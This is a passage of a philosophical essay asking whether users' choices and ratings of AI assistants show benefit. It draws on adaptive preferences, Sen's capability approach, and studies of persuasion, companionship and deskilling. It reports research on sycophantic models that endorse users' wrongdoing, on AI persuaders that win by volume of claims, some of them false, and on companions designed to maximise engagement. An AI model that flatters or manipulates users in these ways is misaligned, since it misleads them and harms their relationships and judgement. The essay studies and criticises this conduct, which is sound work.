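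Approval was well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had actually acted against her values or adopted a judgement that was not hers. It was above average when she had apparently come to believe something false. This may be because the first two kinds of sign often included regret, while people who hold a false belief do not know that it is false. A company can therefore learn from users' ratings about harms that users notice, as defenders of choice would expect, but it may also receive higher ratings for harms that users do not notice.

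High approval does not automatically make an assistant worse. In a further test, the researchers used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had a standard reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, which suggests that the reward model did not simply favour such answers but did not protect users from them either.

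Assigning people to an assistant at random and asking all of them to rate it avoids the problem of self-selected raters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the other as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

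These effects are hard to interpret because the second version was instructed to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable whatever she said. Some people may have preferred the agreeable version because the other one scolded them, and its disapproval may explain part of the difference in how right they felt. The agreeable version was realistic, however, in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. In a separate test on 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the poster, 11 commercial models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

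Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that one conversation could make people less willing to repair a relationship. The "dependence" in the title refers to what people said they would do after a brief encounter. Their answers show that they liked agreement, but not that the conversation had made them like it more.

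### How long persuasion lasts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged text messages with a persuader without being told whether it was human, and the researchers measured changes in their opinions straight after the conversation and months later. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

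The models' advantage seems to have come from how many claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human replies, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

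The models could also change behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

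One conversation with a model that is trying hard to persuade therefore has little lasting effect. This is reassuring about Hayek's condition, since most assistants aren't instructed to persuade their users of anything in particular. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of conversations lasting about 15 minutes, whereas an assistant may talk to the same person every day. They leave repeated conversations to future research. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users of the warm and cold models differed in their wish for AI companionship only after a month of use, so a short test may miss some effects as well as exaggerate others.

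### Belief, attachment, demand and values

The evidence is strongest for changes in belief. Experiments on persuasion and flattery show these changes in large samples of online volunteers immediately after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that, after a month, British adults who had used a warm model were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. This effect did not appear after a single session. Such a belief could easily affect what someone wants from an assistant, because a user who thinks the assistant has feelings may stay with it out of loyalty.

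The best evidence on attachment comes from the same trial, which also measured behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay longer to say goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one conversation. The two trials recruited separately, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than cold ones, which suggests that some of the attachment came from talking to the model regularly, whatever its manner. Nobody has reported whether participants still missed the model a few weeks later.

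The evidence on demand is narrower, consisting mainly of what people said they would do. The question in the longer trial was about AI companionship in general, and a person whose wish for companionship grew while using one company's model might satisfy it with a rival's. This is a better fit for Galbraith's claim that production as a whole creates wants than for the charge that a company creates demand for its own product. Conversations about personal matters also raised the wish for companionship by 7.5 points compared with conversations about policy, slightly more than warmth did. Outside a trial, users mostly choose their own topics, so they may do as much as the company to create the new want.

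None of these studies shows that an assistant changed anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the lasting principles people apply across many different situations, and a few weeks of ratings or a single transcript are unlikely to reveal a change in those. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI changed people's moral stance, but a person can change her mind about a moral question because she has learned new facts, without changing her values. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas with the model every week, but have left the results for another paper. There is reasonable evidence that a month with a warm assistant could leave the novelist fonder of its company than she expected, and that its praise could make her surer of her book. It is still unknown whether the assistant could make her care less about hearing the truth.

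## Adaptive preferences and users with few alternatives

A user's choice can be poor evidence of what is good for her even if no assistant has ever changed what she wants, because she may have given up on something better before she started using one. The philosopher Jon Elster described the general problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that some grapes are sour after finding that he can't reach them. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do him no harm. Elster found this hard to accept, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call a preference that has changed to fit the available options an adaptive preference. The argument from choice assumes that users' preferences have not adapted in this way.

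### Wanting less and settling for less

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the change happens without the fox's awareness and relieves the pain of wanting what he cannot have. Other responses to a missing option can look the same from the outside. Suppose a lonely widower cannot afford a therapist and talks to a chatbot every evening. His preference is adaptive if he has come to think, without realising why, that he wouldn't want a therapist even if one were free. But he may only be resigned, and would see a therapist tomorrow if he could pay. He may have tried therapy for a year and learned from experience that he finds the chatbot more useful. Or he may have deliberately trained himself to enjoy what he can afford, which Elster called character planning.

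AI researchers can easily overlook these distinctions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation and learning as separate causes of changing preferences, but note that one way to design an AI system to handle these changes is to assume that they all come from people learning what they want. A system built on that assumption would treat the widower's loss of interest in therapists as something he had discovered about himself.

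Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, separates adaptation from resignation by asking what the person prefers the chosen option to. His example is a teenager who ranks three careers:

composer > philosopher > lawyer

She discovers that she isn't talented enough to compose great music, so she takes up philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, and her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference is adaptive only if the ranking becomes

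philosopher > composer > lawyer

and it changes because composing is out of reach. She would then choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. Giving something up because it costs too much is not adaptation either. A fox who learns that the climb would exhaust him can walk away still believing that the grapes are sweet.

When composing is unavailable, the teenager chooses philosophy under either ranking, so we can't tell from her choice which ranking she has. The chatbot company has the same problem with the widower. He logs in every evening whether he is resigned to going without a therapist or has stopped wanting one. Ten more years of this data wouldn't help the company tell which is true, because he never gets to choose between the chatbot and a therapist.

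His contentment wouldn't settle the matter. Enoch cites a paper by the philosopher Peter Railton, which draws on other researchers' findings about people with colostomy bags. Those with permanent bags report higher wellbeing than those with temporary ones, yet they would still prefer to live without a bag. The widower may likewise be happy with his chatbot and still want a therapist.

Adaptation is nearly the reverse of Galbraith's dependence effect, because a lack of supply removes or redirects a want, whereas in Galbraith's case supply adds one. The earlier illustration began with people who had 10 units of want, of which existing goods met 8. Suppose they stop wanting the other 2. The count of satisfied wants stays at 8, but unmet want falls from 2 to 0 and the share of wants met rises from 80% to 100%. The measure that suited the anxious mouthwash buyer therefore makes giving up look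 like an improvement, even though nobody has received anything.

The assistant's maker may also have had no part in the change. If the widower gave up on therapists years before he downloaded the app, the chatbot did not influence that change in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A company could avoid manipulating anyone and still succeed because other circumstances had reduced what its users wanted.

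### History, hidden causes and flourishing

Elster defined adaptive preferences by how they form. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with him that they threaten people's autonomy but argues that he never explained why. Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains once we set aside desires that arise from irrational mechanisms, including adaptive preference formation, so he could not use autonomy to show what is wrong with that mechanism. The fault also can't simply be that the process is unconscious, because people rarely set out to become hungry or sleepy, and the resulting desires to eat or sleep are not suspect.

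Colburn answers that adaptive preferences have covert explanations. An explanation is covert if it would stop being the right one once the person knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. If someone in the audience finds out, she may think of her own reason for wanting ice cream, or she may regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames alone no longer explain a preference she sincerely holds. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for believing it is that they hang too high. Character planning doesn't have a covert explanation, since the planner knows what she is doing. *Recognising the importance of preference change*, a 2022 call for research on preferences in the age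 of AI, cites Colburn in arguing that people can care about how a preference was formed as well as which preference it is.

Other philosophers draw the distinction differently. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. A fox who still loves ripe fruit but despises this ripe bunch has preferences that fit together badly. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, warns that people can also compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. Someone who trains herself to hope for nothing may know exactly why she is doing it, so she would pass Colburn's test.

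The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers both what people prefer and how they came to prefer it. She lists functions central to a human life and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, even when they are widespread and held by the people they harm. She describes women who apparently felt no anger about their living conditions until a government programme encouraged them to question those conditions. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

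In *Adaptive preferences*, Serene Khader also defines the problem in terms of wellbeing, which she understands in a way that allows for different cultures' ideas of a good life. She considers a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and is causally connected to the oppressive conditions in which it formed. One sign of that connection is that the preference would disappear under better conditions. She thinks defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy makes it too easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

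These definitions cover different cases. The fox's preference is adaptive for Elster and Colburn but hardly for Khader, because a fox can flourish without grapes. Enoch discusses a woman who eats too little so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, as is the custom in her community. If she knows that the custom is the reason and approves of it, her preference need not involve anything covert. But it damages her health, so Khader's definition applies.

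### Adapting for good reasons

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptation, arguing that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates these from the unworthy ones by how the person herself appraises them. The teenager will probably have a happier career if she loves philosophy wholeheartedly than if she spends forty years regretting the symphonies she couldn't write. If she reflects on this and is glad of the change, it seems officious to tell her that her preference is defective.

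Enoch agrees that adapting is often a very good idea, and sometimes a way to survive, but he thinks it usually involves reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the pain of wanting the grapes gives the fox a reason to stop wanting them but is not evidence about how they taste. When a company cites its users' preferences as evidence that its assistant is good, any preference that a user adopted because it was less painful is weak evidence, however sensible it was to adopt it.

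A person's appraisal of her own preferences can also have adapted to her circumstances. The woman who goes hungry may approve of her preference, and approve of that approval, because she has never known a household that worked differently. Preferences like hers, which most worry Bruckner's opponents, would then pass his test.

Critics of the concept of adaptive preferences object instead that the label insults people who are choosing well among bad options. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* considers a mother who cannot feed her daughter and marries a man with money so that the girl will survive. Khader's taxonomy classes such forced choices as adaptive preferences, and the paper argues against doing so. The mother's preferences seem sound, but she lacks a better way to feed her child.

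Khader replies that an acceptable theory has to take this risk of confusion seriously. She says theorists should look for the barriers that limit people's options, be careful about judging other cultures, and assume that people generally desire their own flourishing. For the widower, this would mean finding out what a therapist costs and how far away his children live before deciding that something is wrong with what he wants. It would also answer much of Zuckerberg's complaint that critics can't see what people get out of AI companions.

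### When adaptation weakens consent

A preference that makes poor evidence might still authorise what a company does, just as a man who foolishly sells his house has still sold it. Enoch asks when an adaptive preference weakens consent. He thinks consent matters because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two values within autonomy, sovereignty and nonalienation. A person has sovereignty when she has the last word on a matter, and nonalienation when her own deep commitments determine it. Adaptation leaves her sovereignty intact, since she still decides, but in his view it damages nonalienation when an injustice towards her shaped the preference.

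Suppose the teenager, now a contented philosopher, lets a friend take her musical instruments. If she lost interest in music because she lacked talent, her consent is valid and the friend isn't stealing. If she lost interest because somebody lied to her about her talent, her consent may not have full force, and Enoch thinks this is true even if the liar was someone other than the friend. He holds that an injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it contributes to the preference in the right way, though he admits he can't say exactly what that way is. For example, a kidnap victim who learns to love the piano in the room where he is held has a taste that is his own, although he wouldn't have acquired it without the crime. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how much it shaped the preference. He allows that a person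 can later make such a preference her own by endorsing it, knowing how she came to have it.

Enoch's criterion can distinguish between people whose psychology is identical. Two widowers, for example, might both have stopped wanting a therapist, one because he lives on a remote island where no therapist has ever practised, and the other because his insurer unlawfully refused to pay for one. Elster and Colburn would judge their preferences the same way, but on Enoch's criterion only the second man's consent is weakened. To apply the criterion to everyone who can't afford therapy, we would first have to decide whether the lack of affordable care is an injustice or a misfortune, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

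Enoch does not think weakened consent is itself a reason to interfere. Taking the chatbot away from a man who is merely resigned would remove his best option. But Enoch also points out that consent is often comparative. Whether or not his preference has adapted, the widower who subscribes agrees to a chatbot rather than another silent evening, but he doesn't agree to having only those two choices.

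### Supplying the missing option

Adaptation is hard to detect while an option is missing, so the obvious test is to supply the option and see what the person does. We can learn little from his behaviour, though, unless we also know what he said he wanted before he had the option.

| Before the option opens | After it opens | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| He says he wants it | He takes it | He was resigned, and the want survived |
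| He says he doesn't want it | He takes it | His preference had adapted, he has learned something, or the new option created a want |
| He says he doesn't want it | He declines it | He has a settled preference, or an adaptation that has lasted |
| He says he wants it | He declines it | He wanted it less than he thought, or it has costs he hadn't foreseen |

He reverses himself in both the second row and the fourth. We would expect him to take something he said he didn't want if his preference had adapted, but there are two other possible explanations. He may have wanted it all along and not known he could have it, just as the women in Nussbaum's example may have always wanted clean water and not known that the government could supply it, though they may also have adapted to bad conditions. Or the offer may have created the preference, so a reversal doesn't prove that the later preference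 is the true one. Hayek's schoolchildren come to want novels after somebody gives them novels, and nobody supposes that they had been suppressing that desire. If every reversal uncovered a person's real wants, Bob's appetite for conspiracy theories would be his real preference too, since he acquired it after the system showed him some.

A preference may be unsound even if it lasts after the person's circumstances improve. The kidnap victim still loves the piano after his release, and there is nothing wrong with that preference. But the woman who goes hungry might also keep her habit if food became plentiful, because the custom she learned it from would still be there.

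### A widower who prefers a chatbot to people

There is good reason to think AI companions ease loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as contact with a human stranger. In another study it describes, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The paper cautions that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Company as good as a friendly stranger's is much better than none, so these results support the widower's choice given what he has, but they don't show that he would be right to prefer an AI companion to a therapist or an old friend.

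Some users do say they prefer AI to people. According to *How AI Chatbots Create Artificial Intimacy*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, researchers at Brigham Young University found in 2025 that 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner, and that 21% of those preferred communicating with AI to engaging with a real person. Enoch would want to know which real person they had in mind. Someone who compares the chatbot with an impatient brother may be ranking his actual options correctly, while someone who would now turn down a kind and attentive partner has changed more. The 21% figure doesn't show how many people are in each group.

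A researcher could test the widower's preference by asking whether he would want a therapist and then paying for one. The sessions would have to continue for months, since the first few may be uncomfortable and the chatbot is available at two in the morning. If he said beforehand that he preferred the chatbot but later preferred the therapist, that would be a reason to discount his old subscription as evidence of what served him best, although it wouldn't show that the chatbot had harmed him. A trial that offered free therapy to a random selection of heavy users of companion chatbots would also show how many of the others change their minds without it.

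Companies sometimes take an option away, which can show whether users' preferences adapt to the loss. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* reported in February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o, that some people with AI companions were mourning the model, even though OpenAI said it had built the model's warmth into its successors. At least at first, they still wanted GPT-4o rather than deciding, as sour grapes would predict, that it had never been much good. This suggests that preferences do not automatically adapt to every loss.

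The greater danger may be that a companion changes the options themselves. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaced human contact and made loneliness worse, particularly for people who already had little support. A man who sees his friends less because he has a chatbot will gradually lose some of them. He may then hope for less company and value the chatbot more, so adaptation and the dependence effect reinforce each other.

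Arnet (2025) objects that demand for AI companions depends on loneliness. This alone is a weak objection, since demand for dating agencies also depends on loneliness, and demand for painkillers depends on pain. It becomes serious if a company prolongs the condition it treats, and Muldoon and Parke (2025) allege this in *Cruel companionship*. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises their charge as exploiting loneliness through designs that maximise engagement. It also cites an objection by a writer named Jacobs that companions merely move loneliness into a new medium.

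*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports another criticism, from an analyst named Raedler, that companions can turn loneliness into a private problem for apps to solve. Suppose a health service cut its budget for therapists because lonely people had stopped asking for them. It would be mistaking their adaptation to limited options for a lack of need, and the next widower would have even fewer options.

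### A worker who stops wanting to write unaided

Suppose a charity's grants officer used to enjoy writing reports. Her employer now expects twice as many, which she can manage only with an AI assistant, and after two years she says she doesn't want to write without one. She may have learned that the assistant writes better reports. Or she may know that she would miss the next deadline if she wrote a report alone, in which case she could still prefer to write unaided if all else were equal. Her preference is adaptive only if she has come to believe that writing was always drudgery, and believes it because her job no longer leaves her time to write unaided.

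The values she absorbed at work may also matter. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. The post suggests that such consent may not be completely effective. An officer who has learned to judge her days by how many reports she finishes is in a similar but milder situation. On Enoch's scale, this would weaken her consent only slightly, if at all, because a heavy workload is rarely a grave injustice.

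To widen her options, her employer might give her a free week to write one report alone. If she declined, her choice might still not reflect a settled preference, because two years without practice could have made her slow. In Stigler and Becker's terms, she may now get less enjoyment from an hour of writing although her tastes are the same. Permission to write alone doesn't restore the option she had when she was in practice. *SPEAR* (2026), which sets out principles for work between people and AI agents, recommends long-term studies of whether users can still revise their earlier choices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system may pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it.

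A fairer test would be to give the officer a few months to recover her skill and then ask her again. If she then loved writing, we would know that her earlier indifference had depended on being out of practice. That wouldn't show that she should have refused the assistant, just as rediscovering mental arithmetic wouldn't show that someone should have refused a calculator. Khader's definition probably doesn't apply to her, since people can flourish without drafting their own reports. The case would be more serious if she had lost the ability to work out what she thought.

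### A user who no longer expects privacy

Suppose that every popular assistant stores its users' conversations, and that a student who once hesitated to tell one about her health no longer expects privacy. *SPEAR* treats it as a success when users' expectations match how a system actually behaves, and the student's case meets that standard. But she can correctly expect no privacy and still want it, and resent not having it.

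Her choice of assistant is no evidence on this point. If all the options store her conversations, she will pick one that does however much she minds, just as the doctor could not escape a bias that both drug companies shared. On Enoch's comparative view of consent, she has agreed to use one assistant rather than another, but not to the storage of her conversations.

If she says she has nothing to hide, and has come to say it because no assistant would let her hide anything, her preference may well have adapted. A company could test this far more cheaply than anyone could supply therapists, by offering the same assistant at the same price without storing conversations. If she had always minded the storage and now switched, she had only been resigned to it. If she had said she didn't care and then switched, her preference might have adapted, or she might never have thought about it until she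 was offered the choice. If she didn't switch, the reason would be less clear, because an assistant that stores nothing can't remember her between days, and she may be giving up privacy to keep that memory. The company would therefore need to let her choose which conversations it keeps.

The student also differs from the widower in who limited her options. The chatbot companies did not cause the shortage of therapists, but they declined to offer privacy, and they benefit from her indifference to it. If she was entitled to privacy, then on Enoch's criterion their wrong shaped her preference, which weakens her consent even if she sincerely no longer minds. If she was not entitled to it, her consent may stand, though it is still poor evidence that she is better off without privacy.

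## Sen's objections and what an assistant enables people to do

Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences look for faults in how some preferences form. Amartya Sen doubted that preferences could show how well a person's life is going, even when they formed without such faults. He argued that people often choose things for reasons other than their own advantage, that contented people may be badly off, and that what a person could have done matters as well as what she did. These objections are independent of one another, and they challenge different premises of the argument from choice.

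### Choosing against one's own interest

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the assumption that people act only from self-interest, which the economist Francis Edgeworth had called the first principle of economics. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace Sen's argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with a person who hears that others are being tortured, an example quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012). Her concern is sympathy if the news makes her sick, and commitment if she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

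Someone who acts from sympathy relieves her own distress along with the other person's, so we can still infer something about her welfare from her choice. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, therefore regards sympathy as less of a threat to the orthodox theory of rational choice than commitment is. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Suppose the novelist cancels the warm assistant because she disapproves of how the company pays its raters, although she still thinks it is the best one for her work. To the company, she looks like a customer who prefers a rival. People who follow a rule can mislead an observer in the same way, like the polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl.

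Sen also denied that a single ranking of options could represent everything that motivates a person. He proposed that people also rank their own rankings. For example, someone who ranks lamb above vegetarian food may wish she ranked them the other way round. Similarly, the novelist may open the warm assistant every morning and wish she were the kind of writer who preferred the candid one. Her subscription shows that she uses the warm assistant, but not that she has this wish. Sen accepted that observing people's choices alone could not establish the role of commitment, and thought economists would need other evidence, including introspection and discussion. A company would likewise have to ask its customers why they stayed.

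This is a serious objection to treating choices as evidence of benefit. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that choices authorise an assistant's values, because a customer who subscribes out of conviction authorises them at least as fully as one who subscribes out of convenience. Sen also said that the importance of commitment varies from field to field. It may be small when people choose software.

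### Contented and badly off

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen described beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* quotes his conclusion that their deprivations are "suppressed and muffled in the scale of utilities". He returned to the subject in *Development as Freedom* (1999). In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites that book as a reason for developers not to treat satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare when aligning AI systems.

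Sen relied less on the idea of adaptation than Elster did, because he wanted to know how well off people were, not how their preferences had formed. A servant who works around the clock is badly off whether she stopped wanting rest without noticing or deliberately decided to stop thinking about it. Someone with no legs may be delighted by a bicycle, but she still has no way of getting around, and her delight doesn't show that she wouldn't value being able to.

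Allocating help by satisfaction can also send it to the wrong people. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen imagined a disabled person who gets a great deal of pleasure from very little, and an able-bodied person who is hard to please. Anyone who tried to make them equally happy would give more to the able-bodied one. An AI company that uses ratings to decide what to improve could make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant works badly in Yoruba, but a Yoruba speaker who has never before had software in her own language gives it five stars, while a London lawyer who expects perfection gives it three. If the company improves the product wherever ratings are lowest, its engineers will work on the lawyer's problems instead of hers.

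Contented users are not necessarily deprived. Most people who pay for an assistant are not destitute, and many have used several assistants and can compare them. The objection is strongest for people who have had nothing better, such as the Yoruba speaker or someone whose first source of medical advice is a chatbot.

### Fasting, starving and the set of possible lives

A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat. Sen thought any account of how they are doing should include this difference, which we miss if we look only at what each has eaten. He therefore described lives in terms of functionings and capability. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, holding a job or having friends. A person's capability is the set of functionings she could achieve, and so her real freedom to choose how to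 live.

How much functioning a person gets from a good depends on what Sen called conversion factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts them into three kinds. For example, how much mobility a bicycle gives a woman depends on her fitness and ability to ride (personal factors), whether her society lets women cycle (a social factor) and whether there are decent roads (an environmental factor). The same AI assistant subscription likewise does more for a fluent reader than for a weak one, and more for a student whose university permits AI than for one whose university forbids it.

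In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen put the idea into symbols:

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

- x is a bundle of goods, and X contains all the bundles the person could obtain
- c(x) lists the useful properties of those goods, such as a bicycle's power to carry someone
- f is one way of using them, and F contains all the ways open to her, which depend on her body, skills and surroundings
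- b is the combination of functionings that results
- Q(X) is her capability, which contains every b she could reach

How happy she is with b is a further question, for which Sen used a separate function.

Each b is a whole combination, which matters because people can often do either of two things but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could take a job that feeds her children, or could stay at home and look after them properly. No b in her set contains both. The grants officer who stopped wanting to write unaided had a milder version of this problem, since she could write her own reports or meet her deadlines, but not both.

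Capability also depends on more than the number of options people have. Sen pointed out that eradicating malaria makes people freer without giving them another option, and a tenth brand of washing powder adds almost nothing to their freedom. By the same reasoning, a company that offers a tenth assistant personality probably does little for its users' freedom.

### Two satisfied students

Suppose two students, Hana and Joel, use the same assistant for their weekly essays and are equally pleased with it. Hana can still write and argue without it, but Joel can do neither.

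| | Hana | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the assistant | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Renews at £20 a month | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a good essay with it | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a good essay without it | Yes | No |
| Defends the essay in a seminar, with no device | Yes | No |

Hana and Joel reveal the same preference, since each pays £20 for the assistant when they could go without it. In Sen's formula they also have the same X, because they can obtain the same things. They differ in F, because Hana knows how to use a library book and paper to write an argument and Joel doesn't. If X₀ is everything they could obtain except the assistant, Hana's Q(X₀) includes writing a good essay and Joel's does not. Joel's capability is smaller even while he subscribes, because he can't consult the assistant in exams, seminars or quarrels with landlords.

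A price rise would distinguish Hana from Joel, but in a misleading way. If the company charged £60, Hana might leave and Joel would have to stay. An economist who measured benefit by willingness to pay would conclude that the assistant benefits Joel more.

He may be right. If Joel has a severe difficulty with written language and could never have produced an essay, the assistant has given him something he did not have, and his willingness to pay reflects that. But if Joel wrote well at school and has since lost the habit, part of what he would pay only makes up for a loss that the assistant helped to cause. It would be a mistake to count that part as a benefit, just as it would be to credit Galbraith's doctor for treating the pedestrians he had run over. Or Joel may never have been able to write but would have learned during his degree without the assistant, which is also a loss.

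Comparing Joel with Hana therefore shows that he has less capability than she does, but not how the assistant affected his capability. To learn that, we would need to compare his capability with what it would have been without the assistant.

### When it is safe to depend on a tool

Dependence alone is not evidence of harm. A short-sighted woman can't drive without her spectacles, but her eyes would be no better if she had never worn them, and she can do far more with them. Satellite navigation is a closer comparison to an assistant because it may weaken drivers' own navigation skills. Most drivers still gain, since they can reach places they would never have attempted and their phones rarely fail. Few people value wayfinding for its own sake, but a mountain guide might, and she would also be in more danger if her phone failed.

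Writing and arguing differ from wayfinding because people need these skills to check the tool's work. A driver whose satellite navigation sends her to the wrong town will find out when she arrives. Joel needs to be able to follow an argument to notice that his assistant has given him a bad one, and he lacks that skill. He would also need it to decide whether he ought to rely on an assistant so much.

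It also matters who controls the tool. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Alexander holds that a capability is incomplete if it depends on other people's goodwill. A disabled woman who can go out whenever her friends agree to drive her is less free than one who owns an adapted car, even if the friends have never refused. Joel's optician can't alter his spectacles once she has sold them to him, but the company behind his assistant can raise the price, change what it will discuss or retire the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o from people who were attached to it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adds that relying on an AI system for something critical itself raises the stakes, because people become vulnerable to the system's faults. Joel would be safer with several good rivals to switch to, which supports the exit argument,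 but switching wouldn't make him any better at writing.

### What happens to unaided skill

Researchers have begun to measure how well people work without AI after using it. The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that 19 very experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

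The doctors may have come to rely on the software to spot adenomas, but nobody randomly assigned them to use it, and other things changed between the two periods. Including examinations with AI, the centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The rate with AI, 25.3%, was also below the earlier unaided rate. Since such software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The fall is a reason for concern, but the study cannot show how much of it came from lost skill.

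Randomised trials give firmer evidence, though mostly about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. Some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, prepared with teachers' help. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the books-only group.

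Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. This matters for the argument from choice because their satisfaction would not have warned them or the company of the loss. The tutoring version shows that AI does not inevitably cause it. Both versions used the same model and differed in how the researchers had set it up to respond.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it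 write the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have learned more in any case.

These trials suggest that a student like Joel could easily fail to learn to write. They provide little evidence that Hana would forget how, because they tested new material over a short time, and only the Polish study looked at people who were already skilled. A lower score without the tool also matters less if people will always have the tool. If every examination room had reliable software that more than made up for the decline in doctors' unaided skill, patients would be better off. They would be worse off wherever the software was missing or failed.

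### London and Heidari's account of assistance

London and Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, use Sen's framework to define when an AI system really assists someone. Their formula has separate terms for the person's characteristics and the conditions of her society. It also distinguishes her considered values, v, from passing preferences, u, that she may act on without thinking about her plans.

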